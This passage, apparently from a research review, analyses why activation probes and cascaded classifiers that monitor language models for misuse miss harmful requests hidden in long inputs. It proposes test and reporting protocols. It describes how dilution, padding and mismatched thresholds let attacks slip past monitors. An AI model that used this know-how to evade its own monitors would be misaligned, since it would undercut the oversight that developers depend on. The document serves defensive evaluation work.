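The maximum had the higher AUROC in all six comparisons, and its lead grew with length on two of the three models. This is consistent with dilution, since one false sentence makes up a smaller share of a longer answer. But the detectors were trained and tested on answers produced under the same token limit, so the study does not test a length shift. The prompts for longer answers also asked for more points, and the share of answers with errors changed. At the 1,024-token limit, the training set for Llama-3.3-70B had only 35 hallucinated answers, and the smallest model's answers averaged only 391 tokens.

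In tests on short answers, probe performance depended on whether the features were computed before or after taking the maximum. Taking the maximum of the raw activations first did worse than the mean in 9 of 12 comparisons. Computing the features first made the maximum better in all 12. A maximum taken too early can combine numbers from unrelated tokens before the probe has computed features for any of them.

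A second comparison found a smaller difference. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used activations from the prompt and the model's written reasoning to predict whether its final reply would be harmful. Across seven reasoning models and four kinds of training data, AUROC averaged 0.925 for the maximum, 0.913 for the mean and 0.720 for the last token. The last-token score changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a 0-to-1 scale, so it depended heavily on where the researchers read it.

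One test in this study comes closer to measuring the effect of a length shift. The researchers trained the probes on examples placed in a short template that asked whether each was harmful, without any reasoning, then tested them on full reasoning traces. The maximum did better than the mean on five of the seven models. On the two Gemma models it did about nine points worse, with AUROCs of 0.862 against 0.953 on one and 0.817 against 0.903 on the other. After training on real reasoning traces, the maximum did slightly better than the mean on both. The maximum may therefore be more sensitive to a mismatch between training and use, at least on some models.

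The mean probably does well on reasoning traces because a model preparing a harmful answer often reasons about the subject throughout, so most tokens carry some evidence. McKenzie and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why the mean worked in their high-stakes probes. A developer who expects this kind of evidence has less reason to accept the extra false alarms that come with using the maximum. The mean is still a poor choice for detecting a single request hidden in a codebase.

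### When the token scores are wrong

None of these rules, including a maximum or a windowed average, corrects the error if earlier text has reversed the token scores themselves, as in the Gemma conversations about consciousness and chakras. Training on long inputs could help a probe handle changes that occur in its training data, but there is little reason to expect a probe trained on long codebases to handle a conversation in which the model has taken on a new role.

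Typos cause a milder version of the problem, and *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how much aggregation helps. On three open models, a typo rotated the activation at the affected token by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, but the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. The researchers then tested probes for malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, with thresholds set to an FPR of 1%. A last-token probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts without typos, but 85.4% when there were a few near the end of the message. Probes that used the whole message lost at most half a percentage point.

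Aggregation helped much less when the errors affected the whole message. With a typo in every second word, attention and maximum probes lost about 3.8 points, and a probe that averaged over every token lost 16.8. Averaging or selecting tokens works when most activations are still normal. A long conversation that changes the model's role could affect every later token, which is more like having typos throughout the message.

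Last-token probes can instead be improved by reading the activation at a better position. David and colleagues added a short fixed suffix after the message, in a separate copy of the model's stored state so that the user's conversation did not change. Reading the activation at the end of the suffix reduced the loss caused by nearby typos to 0.6 points. Training on messages with typos left a loss of 3.7 points.

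The 2025 Anthropic study tested a suffix that asks the model whether the input contains harmful biological information. It performed about as well as the moving average, but the researchers estimated that it needs roughly 3% of the compute used to run the monitored model, compared with 0.1% for the moving average. The suffix could help in long prompts by directing the model's attention back to the relevant passage, but it still relies on that attention to find the passage. Neither study measured how well a suffix works after hundreds of thousands of tokens.

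## Why does the failure recur in deployed systems?

Developers usually build probes in a way that favours short text at every stage. Experts label short examples, activations from long text take up a lot of storage, and developers set thresholds on the short data they already have. Products also change after the probe is finished. Google's researchers, Anthropic and OpenAI all describe pairing a probe with a model that takes more compute to run and checks some of the probe's decisions. But inputs the probe scores as clearly harmless usually don't reach the second model.

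### Short examples and short thresholds

Labelling time may be one reason probes are trained on short prompts. In the Gemini study, cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attacks and short hard negatives. An expert can judge a one-line question about SQL injection in seconds, but reading a 900,000-token prompt would take about 45 hours at 250 words a minute, assuming a token is three-quarters of a word. Kramár and colleagues avoided this work by wrapping labelled requests in code, but that method produces only long prompts in which irrelevant text surrounds a self-contained request. Their stated reason for training on short prompts is the computing that long prompts require, so the role of labelling is an inference from how they built the data.

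The storage needed for training activations grows with prompt length. At the 8 gigabytes per layer already estimated for a million-token prompt, the study's 3,175 training prompts would need about 26 gigabytes per layer if each had 1,000 tokens, and 26 terabytes if each had a million. A probe that reads 32 layers would need 32 times as much. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk for single-layer probes because it makes new designs faster to test. Even their long-context test set was too big for one node of Google's AI processors, so they had to split it across many ordinary processors.

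Setting a threshold takes much less storage, because the developer only has to keep one final score per prompt. But the Gemini thresholds also came from short data. The study measures nine error rates on test data, and the validation set covered only two of them: false alarms on ordinary short prompts and misses on short attacks. The ordinary validation prompts were not about coding, while the long harmless prompts all were. The researchers chose different kinds of data on purpose, to see how well the thresholds would transfer. (An appendix does list 202 long harmless prompts and 429 long attacks under validation. These may be the long examples that guided the AlphaEvolve search.)

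A bad threshold may go uncorrected in production. If reviewers see only flagged inputs, they will find false alarms but not missed attacks, and any new training examples they collect will resemble the attacks the probe already catches. This is an inference, and developers can avoid the problem by looking for missed attacks in other ways. OpenAI, for example, includes conversations found by its investigations team in its tests.

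### New products on the same model

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains and tunes its probes, which it calls activation classifiers, separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. This process requires a new probe for each new model but not for each new product built on that model, even though a new product can change the probe's inputs just as much.

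The way a model is used can change soon after release, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and by the end of the month OpenAI had added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. With Astra, OpenAI also gave its coding agent, Codex, a new way to preserve and retrieve context when the context window fills up. Earlier versions of Codex summarised the work so far. A summary can leave out the request that started a session, and retrieval can bring that request back in a different place, surrounded by different text. OpenAI's account of tuning covers only new models, so it is an inference that developers make such changes without refitting their probes.

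In a 2026 post on long-running models, OpenAI reports a similar problem in the models themselves, which were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. It argues that evaluations are most useful when they match the length of real runs. The same reasoning applies to probes, although the post contains no evidence about them. Users can also deliberately lengthen their inputs to weaken a detector.

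### How a cascade fails on long inputs

The cascade in the Gemini study uses two thresholds to decide which cases are uncertain. It passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model.

The invented example from the discussion of aggregation shows how dilution affects this arrangement. A 200-token harmful request scores 4 per token, and all other tokens score −1. Suppose the two thresholds are −0.5 and +0.5.

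| Tokens in prompt | Mean probe's score | Decision | Attention probe's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +1.00 | Flag | +3.65 | Flag |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | Ask the language model | +3.17 | Flag |
| 10,000 | −0.90 | Pass | +0.45 | Ask the language model |
| 100,000 | −0.99 | Pass | −0.81 | Pass |

At 100,000 tokens, the cascade passes the request with either probe, without sending it to the language model. The probe seems more confident as it becomes less reliable, because its score moves away from the uncertain range and towards the score of harmless text. Lowering the bottom threshold to −1 would catch the attack but would also send almost every harmless prompt to the expensive language model.

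Anthropic and OpenAI describe cascades that send suspicious cases, rather than uncertain ones, to a second stage. The second stage can clear false alarms, but attacks the probe misses never reach it. At the thresholds in the Gemini study, the attention probe would send only 12% of long attacks to the second stage and the mean probe under 1%, so even a perfect second model could catch no more than that. A developer would probably set a lower threshold for a first stage. That might help the attention probe, but it would do little for the mean probe, which scores long attacks and long harmless prompts almost alike.

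Probes that use a maximum cause a different problem, because they give long harmless prompts higher scores. In a two-threshold cascade, some of these prompts will exceed the upper threshold, and the software will flag them without a second check. Others will go to the language model, which reads the whole prompt. Suppose an operator receives 9,900 prompts of 1,000 tokens and 100 prompts of 900,000. If the cascade sends 8% of the prompts to the language model, the model reads under 1% of all the tokens when those prompts are all short, but 91% when they include all the long ones. The share of prompts sent to the language model can therefore be far lower than the share of tokens it reads.

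### The expensive model can also miss long attacks

Kramár and colleagues tested three Gemini models as classifiers, giving each one the whole input and a fixed detection prompt.

| Model | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

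Flash and Pro missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones. The long and short attacks contain different requests, so this does not show that length helped, but neither model's performance dropped sharply on long attacks as the mean probe's did. Flash-Lite's did, and it missed more than half of the long attacks even though it did better than Pro on the short ones. A developer who compared these models on short prompts could easily choose Flash-Lite to save money.

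A more capable model is not necessarily a better second stage. Pro missed about twice as many long attacks as Flash, but it also flagged fewer hard negatives, so it may just be less likely to label any request harmful. None of eight other detection prompts reduced both false alarms and misses. The prompts were compared only on short inputs, so a different prompt might work better on long ones.

A cascade that blocks a prompt only when both stages agree will miss any attack that either stage misses. The rolling attention probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and Flash missed 6.06%, so together they would miss between 6.06% and 9.09%, depending on how many of their misses overlap. In return, the operator gets fewer false alarms and a lower bill.

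### How much the Gemini cascade gains

The two-threshold cascade can have a lower error than either classifier alone, because each classifier decides the cases it is better at. In the Gemini study, the selected probe had an overall weighted error of 2.64% and Flash had 2.04%. Kramár and colleagues report that combining them gave a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

The cascade's gain depends on sending the right prompts to Flash. If it sent a random 8% of prompts, its expected error would be 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%, which is worse than the 2.04% from Flash alone. When inputs are longer than the probe's training prompts, the cascade may lose this gain because the probe's score no longer indicates which prompts need a second look.

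The size of the gain is also uncertain. The error bars are wide, and the researchers warn that most of the settings they compared have overlapping confidence intervals. They also chose the best setting by comparing many thresholds on the test data, which makes it look somewhat better than it would on new data. A figure near the start of the paper shows the best cascade using Flash 8% of the time, but an appendix gives about 3% of queries for the same setting. A fiftieth of the cost would correspond to 2% if every prompt cost the same, though the cost estimate may describe a different setting.

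The published gain is an average over all the test sets, with no separate figure for long prompts, so it could hide failures on them. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, yet its overall error of 3.53% was lower than Flash-Lite's 3.71%.

McKenzie and colleagues found a similar benefit on much shorter texts. Their cascade sends a language model a fixed percentage of inputs, the ones the probe is least certain about. It did better than either method alone at a range of budgets, even when the language model was a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter Gemma that, used alone, did worse than the probe. This suggests that the two make different mistakes. None of the test inputs exceeded 4,000 tokens, so they did not test whether the probe's uncertainty is still a useful guide on long inputs.

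### What developers say they run

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all described probes for use on real traffic, but their published evidence covers very different things.

Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. They do not say which design or threshold Google chose. The error rates they report are for research probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the production probes could perform better or worse.

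Anthropic describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, using about 1% extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without acting on the result. A low flag rate benefits harmless users, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed. The evidence on attacks comes from the red-teaming exchanges that the researchers cut at 20,000 tokens.

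The second stage of that system averages the probe's score with the score of a small classifier. This worked better than a pair of classifiers that used more compute, because the probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's. On long inputs, however, a weak probe score could reduce the chance of detection in two ways, first by making escalation less likely and then by lowering the average.

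OpenAI introduced its activation classifiers in July 2026, on the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI also scans all conversations for biological and cyber risks in two stages. In the first, activation classifiers and an ordinary text classifier check whether a message concerns either subject. If any of them flags the message, it goes to a reasoning model. The text classifier may catch what a probe misses, so this arrangement is safer than a probe alone unless the same long input weakens both.

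On a deliberately difficult test set, the full two-stage system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. OpenAI does not break these results down by input length or report how the activation classifiers did on their own. The system card also reports that OpenAI's best automated jailbreak initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cyber tasks involving hundreds of tool calls, and on none after further fixes. In every round of its testing before launch, the UK AI Security Institute nevertheless found jailbreaks that worked across many cyber requests, including some that let the model complete long agent tasks. These results are for all the safeguards together and don't show whether length contributed to the failures.

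OpenAI's internal monitoring also starts with activation classifiers, which run on every token the model writes. They escalate possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the agent's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the compute being monitored, but gives no accuracy figures. If a high score on any one token is enough to escalate, longer runs will have more chances of a false alarm, and checking false alarms will use part of that 20%.

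| System | What the developer says it does | Published test of accuracy | Input lengths in that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini | Uses misuse probes in production | Research probes for cyber misuse | Under 10,000 and over 900,000 tokens |
| Anthropic, Constitutional Classifiers++ | Screens all traffic with a probe | Attempts to extract weapons information | Up to 20,000 tokens |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Uses activation classifiers and a reasoning model | Biology and cyber cases, whole system only | Not stated |
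| OpenAI, internal monitoring | Scores every token the model writes | None in the announcement | None |

Only the Google study shows how a probe's accuracy differs between short and very long inputs. The other developers' systems may handle long inputs well, but the published figures do not show that they do.

### Scoring a long input in chunks

*LongGuard* splits long inputs into chunks for guard models, and the same method also limits dilution for a probe. A 200-token request makes up 20% of a 1,000-token chunk, however long the rest of the prompt is. Chunking adds very little computation if the software only regroups the existing token scores.

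Chunks can also make the second stage cheaper. If the probe's scores point to one suspicious stretch of a 900,000-token prompt, the software could send the expensive model only 2,000 tokens from around it, or 1/450 of the text. The second model would have less irrelevant text to process, but it might lack the context that makes a request harmless, such as a contract authorising a security test. Taking the maximum score over many chunks still raises the false-alarm rate, as it did for the guard models.

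The main weakness of checking chunks separately is that it misses harm no single chunk reveals. Suppose a user asks an agent to list the computers on a network, later asks for a script that copies files to an outside server, and finally asks how to delete the access logs. Each request could come from an ordinary system administrator, but together they look like a theft. Overlapping the chunks helps when a boundary cuts a request in half, but not when the requests are 50,000 tokens apart.

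Unlike a text classifier that reads each chunk separately, a probe has some information about earlier chunks, because the activations in a late chunk depend on everything before it, but this may not be enough. In the Gemini study, the rolling attention probe, which averages over only ten tokens at a time, missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks and 9% of the short ones. Flash, which processed the whole conversation, missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks. The probe may also have missed some of them because it was trained on few multi-turn examples.

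OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about long-running agents, which is that a monitor has to assess where a series of actions is leading as well as whether each action is allowed. It rebuilt its safeguards around monitoring whole runs. This only works if the monitor can identify which requests belong together, and some requests to OpenAI's developer interface carry no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI can still check each of these requests and send an alert, but its misalignment monitor cannot join them into a complete run or pause the conversation automatically.

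## How should loss of accuracy with context length be measured and reported?

A developer should measure missed attacks and false alarms separately at each input length, using the same threshold the detector will use in deployment. An average over all lengths can hide an almost total failure at one of them. For example, the Gemini attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks, yet its published overall error was 3.53%.

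### A test protocol

The protocol below combines controls from studies of misuse probes, injection probes and guard models. No published study includes all of them. The specific lengths and counts are suggestions.

1. Write matched pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, on the same subject and with about the same length and format. One request might ask for a script that copies customer records out of a competitor's database, and its partner for a script that backs up the user's own.
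2. Divide the material between training and test before building any long prompts. Every version of a request should be on the same side, along with the documents, repositories and templates that surround it. Otherwise much of the test set may be unusable. In the study by Kramár and colleagues, overlaps with the training data left only 436 of 2,147 long attacks.
3. Place both members of each pair in the same harmless filler, at about 1,000, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1,000,000 tokens. Each longer filler should extend the shorter one, so that as little as possible changes apart from length.
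4. At each length, put the request at the start, in the middle and at the end.
5. Vary the length, the harmful share and the type of surrounding text separately, as in the table below.
6. Add ordinary long prompts from real use. The harmless requests in the pairs are hard negatives and will probably cause more false alarms than ordinary traffic, so the two rates need separate columns.
7. Train a baseline classifier on length and position alone, using only numbers that a monitor would have in use, as Li and colleagues advise. If the pairs match well, its AUROC on them should be close to 0.5. A higher score means that the test contains a shortcut, which the developer should remove before testing the probe.
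8. Choose the probe, layer, aggregation rule and threshold before looking at any long test results, and label later analyses as exploratory.

For a 200-token request, step 5 could have four series:

| Series | Length | Harmful share | Surrounding text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens | Falls from 20% to 0.02% | Code |
| Repetition | 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens | 100% | None |
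| Harmful share | 64,000 tokens | 0.3%, 1.25%, 5% and 20% | Code |
| Text type | 64,000 tokens | 0.3% | Code, news, chat history, retrieved documents |

The repetition series fills the prompt with copies of the request, as in one of Chen and colleagues' two conditions for guard models. If misses rise with length in the filler series but not in the repetition series, dilution is the likely cause. If they rise in both, length itself is probably a problem. Repetition is a lenient test, as it was for the guard models, especially for a probe that takes a maximum.

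If a probe scores every token, the developer should also save the scores of the tokens in the request. If those tokens still score high in a million-token prompt but the final score is low, the aggregation rule caused the low score. If the token scores have dropped, the surrounding text has changed the activations, and a new aggregation rule may not help. This check needs no extra runs of the monitored model.

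The full filler series uses six lengths, three positions and two requests, which makes 36 prompts per pair, or about 8 million tokens. For 300 pairs, the model would process 2.4 billion tokens, three-quarters of them in the longest prompts. Tests with the request at the end can take much less computation, because the model can process a filler once and reuse the stored result for many requests. The developer would still need several different fillers, or the results could depend on the quirks of one codebase. If the miss rate jumps between two lengths, say from 10% at 16,000 tokens to 70% at 64,000, the developer can test a few lengths in between to find where accuracy starts to fall.

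### Three readings of the same scores

The error at a threshold fixed on short data shows how the probe will perform on longer contexts if the operator changes nothing. The error after resetting the threshold at each length shows whether a better threshold would be enough to restore accuracy. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

In an invented example, a developer tests three probes on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, each 256,000 tokens long. All three probes have a threshold of 50, chosen on short data. For each probe, the developer then looks for the lowest threshold that flags no more than 1% of the long harmless prompts.

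| Probe | Scores of harmful prompts | Scores of harmless prompts | Missed, fixed threshold | Missed, reset threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 above 50, 80 from 30 to 40 | 995 below 20, 5 from 45 to 49 | 80% | 0% | 0.996 |
| B | 20 above 50, 80 from 30 to 40 | 970 below 20, 30 from 45 to 49 | 80% | 80% | 0.976 |
| C | 20 above 50, 80 from 10 to 20 | All from 30 to 40 | 80% | 80% | 0.20 |

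At the original threshold, all three probes miss 80 attacks and raise no false alarms, but they need different repairs.

Probe A needs only a new threshold. At 25, it catches every attack and flags five harmless prompts, or 0.5%.

Changing the threshold does not help probe B within the 1% limit, because 30 of the 1,000 harmless prompts score higher than 80 of the 100 attacks. Its AUROC is still 0.976, because those 80 attacks outscore the other 970 harmless prompts and the remaining 20 attacks outscore all 1,000: (20 × 1,000 + 80 × 970) / 100,000 = 0.976. A developer who looked only at AUROC would think B was nearly as good as A. It would be useful to examine the 30 prompts next. If they all contain code for handling passwords, for example, the developer could add similar harmless prompts to the training data. Probe B could also be the first stage of a cascade, where a threshold of 25 would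 send every attack and 3% of harmless prompts to a second model.

Probe C gives most attacks lower scores than any harmless prompt. A second stage would not help much, because the lowest-scoring prompts would be the last to reach it. The developer needs a different aggregation rule, a different layer or new training data, and the scores of the request's own tokens would help in choosing among them.

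Kale and Vishwanath's repaired injection probes showed a similar disagreement in new applications, where they ranked plain-text attacks better than the standard probes did but flagged fewer of them.

An operator can reset a threshold without any examples of attacks, for example by setting it to flag the highest-scoring 1% of normal prompts in each range of lengths, as Kale and Vishwanath did with a new application's tool outputs. The prompts used to set the threshold must be different from those used to measure the error. There must also be enough of them, because with 812 prompts, a 1% threshold depends on the eight highest scores. Attackers can exploit separate thresholds by padding a request until it reaches the range with the most lenient one.

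Kale and Vishwanath also report the share of attacks a probe catches when it flags 5% of clean twins. This measure is useful for comparing probes, but like AUROC it depends on the test labels, so an operator could not set a threshold this way.

### What an overall error hides

The overall error for the Gemini probes combines nine error rates. Two are for false alarms on ordinary traffic, two are for false alarms on hard negatives, and five are for different kinds of missed attack. Kramár and colleagues give these groups weights of 50, 2 and 5.

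Applying the stated weights directly to the nine rates gives about 7.3% for the attention probe, not the published 3.53%. The published totals instead fit a calculation that averages the rates within each group before weighting them:

overall error = (50F + 2H + 5M) / 57,

where F is the average false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, H is the average on hard negatives and M is the average miss rate. For the attention probe, F is 0.15%, H is 6.68% and M is 35.91%, which gives 3.52%. The formula reproduces all 16 totals in the main results to within 0.04 percentage points, a difference that rounding can explain. The study does not describe this averaging step, so the formula is an inference.

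If this weighting is right, the overall error is a poor guide to whether a probe can detect long attacks, because false alarms are weighted heavily and the miss rate on long attacks has only 1/57 of the total weight. If a probe went from catching every long attack to missing every one, its overall error would rise by only 1.75 points, the same as for a four-point rise in false alarms on long ordinary prompts.

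The results in the study's appendix, which give missed attacks even less weight, show more clearly that a low overall error can hide missed long attacks. The attention probe and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have an overall error of 0.94% there, although the probe missed 92% of long attacks and Pro missed only 13%. The mean probe missed every long attack and still had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which missed 55% of them.

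Pooling results from different lengths can hide a failure even without weights. *AprielGuard* tests its guard model on a long test set with 164 cases of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, 39 of 16,000 to 24,000 and 79 of 24,000 to 32,000. If half the cases in each range are unsafe, the model's 96% recall of unsafe content corresponds to about six misses. The miss rate would be about 15% in the longest range if all six were there, or about 30% in the middle range if they were all there instead. The pooled recall would be the same in both cases, and also if the misses were spread evenly.

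### How many long prompts are enough?

The Gemini attention probe raised no false alarms on 812 long harmless prompts, but its true false-alarm rate may not be zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no alarms in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 812 prompts, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.37%, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.37%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives almost the same limit. At that rate, a million long harmless prompts would produce about 3,700 false alarms.

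The number of long attacks in the study is less clear. Kramár and colleagues list 1,718 in the test set and 436 without the overlaps, but nearly all the published miss rates fit a total of 231. The exception, 1.34% for the attention probe trained partly on long prompts, matches 23 out of 1,718. That larger set appears to include requests from the short training data, which could make the probe's miss rate misleadingly low. All of this is inferred from arithmetic, and there may be another explanation.

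If there were 231 attacks, the rolling attention probe missed seven, or 3.03%. The 95% interval around that rate is about 1.5% to 6.1%, assuming the attacks are independent. Since 231 is three times 77, the set could consist of 77 requests in three positions each, though the study does not report this. If the probe tended to catch or miss all three versions of a request together, the upper limit could approach 10%. A developer can allow for this by resampling whole requests, much as Li and colleagues resampled whole tasks.

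Uncertainty in a probe's measured error comes from variation between training runs as well as from a small test set, so a report should give intervals that include both at every length. Kramár and colleagues give error bars for probes that show how much the overall error would change with another 100 training runs. Their error bars for prompted language models show how much it would change with different test prompts. The main Gemini results have no error bars on the separate rates for short and long prompts.

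An operator needs an estimate of how common attacks are to interpret even a precise error rate. Suppose one million long requests include 100 attacks. With an FPR of 1.23% and an FNR of 3.03%, the rolling attention probe would catch 97 attacks and raise about 12,300 false alarms, so only about one flag in 128 would be a real attack.

For half of the flags to be real attacks, the FPR would have to be about 0.01%. Showing that it is this low would require a test on about 30,000 harmless long prompts with no false alarms, 37 times as many prompts as the Gemini study used. Few developers would build a set that large, but an operator can estimate the FPR in a shadow deployment on real long traffic. When attacks are this rare and the probe flags around 1% of prompts, almost every flag is a false alarm, so the share of prompts flagged is close to the FPR. Measuring missed attacks still requires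 a test set with known attacks.

### A reporting table

The table below lists what a developer should publish, with the rolling attention probe as an example. The 95% intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. For attacks, they assume 431 short prompts and 231 long ones, because these counts fit the published percentages, although the study lists 918 short attacks in its test set. For harmless prompts, they use the counts listed in the study.

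| What to report | Gemini rolling attention probe |
|---|---|
| Monitored model and target | Gemini 2.5 Flash, requests for help with cyberattacks |
| Lengths in training | Short prompts only |
| Lengths tested | Attacks under 10,000 tokens and harmless prompts averaging over 900,000, with nothing in between |
| Position of the request | Start, end and before the last repository, with one combined error rate |
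| Surrounding text | Code |
| Truncation | None reported, since all prompts fit the context window |
| Source of the threshold | Short validation prompts |
| FNR, short | 8.58% (6.3% to 11.6%) |
| FNR, long | 3.03% (1.5% to 6.1%) |
| FPR on ordinary traffic, short | 0.7% (0.6% to 0.8%) |
| FPR on ordinary traffic, long | 1.23% (0.7% to 2.3%) |
| FPR on long hard negatives | Not tested |
| Errors with the threshold reset for each length | Not reported |
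| AUROC at each length | Not reported |
| Baseline using length and position only | Not reported |
| Longest length supported by evidence | About 900,000 tokens, for requests surrounded by code |

A reasonable rule for the last row is to report the longest tested length at which the upper ends of both intervals are within the operator's limits, provided they are also within those limits at every shorter tested length. With limits of 20% for missed attacks and 3% for false alarms, the rolling attention probe qualifies up to about 900,000 tokens and the mean probe only on short prompts. The developer should also report any large gap between tested lengths, because a probe that works at both ends of a gap could still fail inside it.

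### What long-context benchmarks already report

Developers of capability benchmarks faced a similar problem earlier. *RULER*, a 2024 benchmark by Hsieh and colleagues, is one of several studies suggesting that models can use less context than their advertised limits.

Newer benchmarks are closer to the reporting table. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight lengths, doubling from 8,000 to about a million tokens. Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to a million changed the rank of 20 models. GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to eighth. Its retrieval score dropped from 88 to 47, but its score for learning from examples in the prompt stayed near 98. Misuse and deception probes could also lose accuracy at different rates, so a length limit for one may not hold for the other.

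Huang and colleagues summarise each ability by the area under its curve of score against length, which is different from AUROC. Lengths from 512,000 to a million tokens account for about half of the total area, and those below 32,000 tokens account for under 3%. An operator whose traffic is mostly short would need very different weights. Huang and colleagues also publish intervals for their scores, corrected for test items that share the same context. A probe test that reuses fillers would need this correction too.

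*LOCA-bench* (2026) covers agent tasks at seven context lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five versions of each task at every length. *CorpusQA* (2026), which tests analysis of large document collections, reports separate scores at 128,000 and one million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.19 at the first length and 50.73 at the second. As in the Gemini probe study, scores at two widely spaced lengths show that accuracy changed but not at what length the change began.

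Benchmarks also differ in how they shorten inputs that exceed a model's context limit. Huang and colleagues cut out the middle, while *LOCA-bench* keeps the end. In a test of a detector, either method could delete the harmful request and then count the detector's failure to flag it as a miss. The reporting table therefore has a row for truncation.

A monitored model's benchmark score cannot replace a test of the probe. Most benchmark scores count correct answers and measure nothing like false alarms on harmless traffic. A probe can also fail on inputs that the model handles well. For example, the mean probe failed on the long attacks that Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly caught when prompted to classify them.
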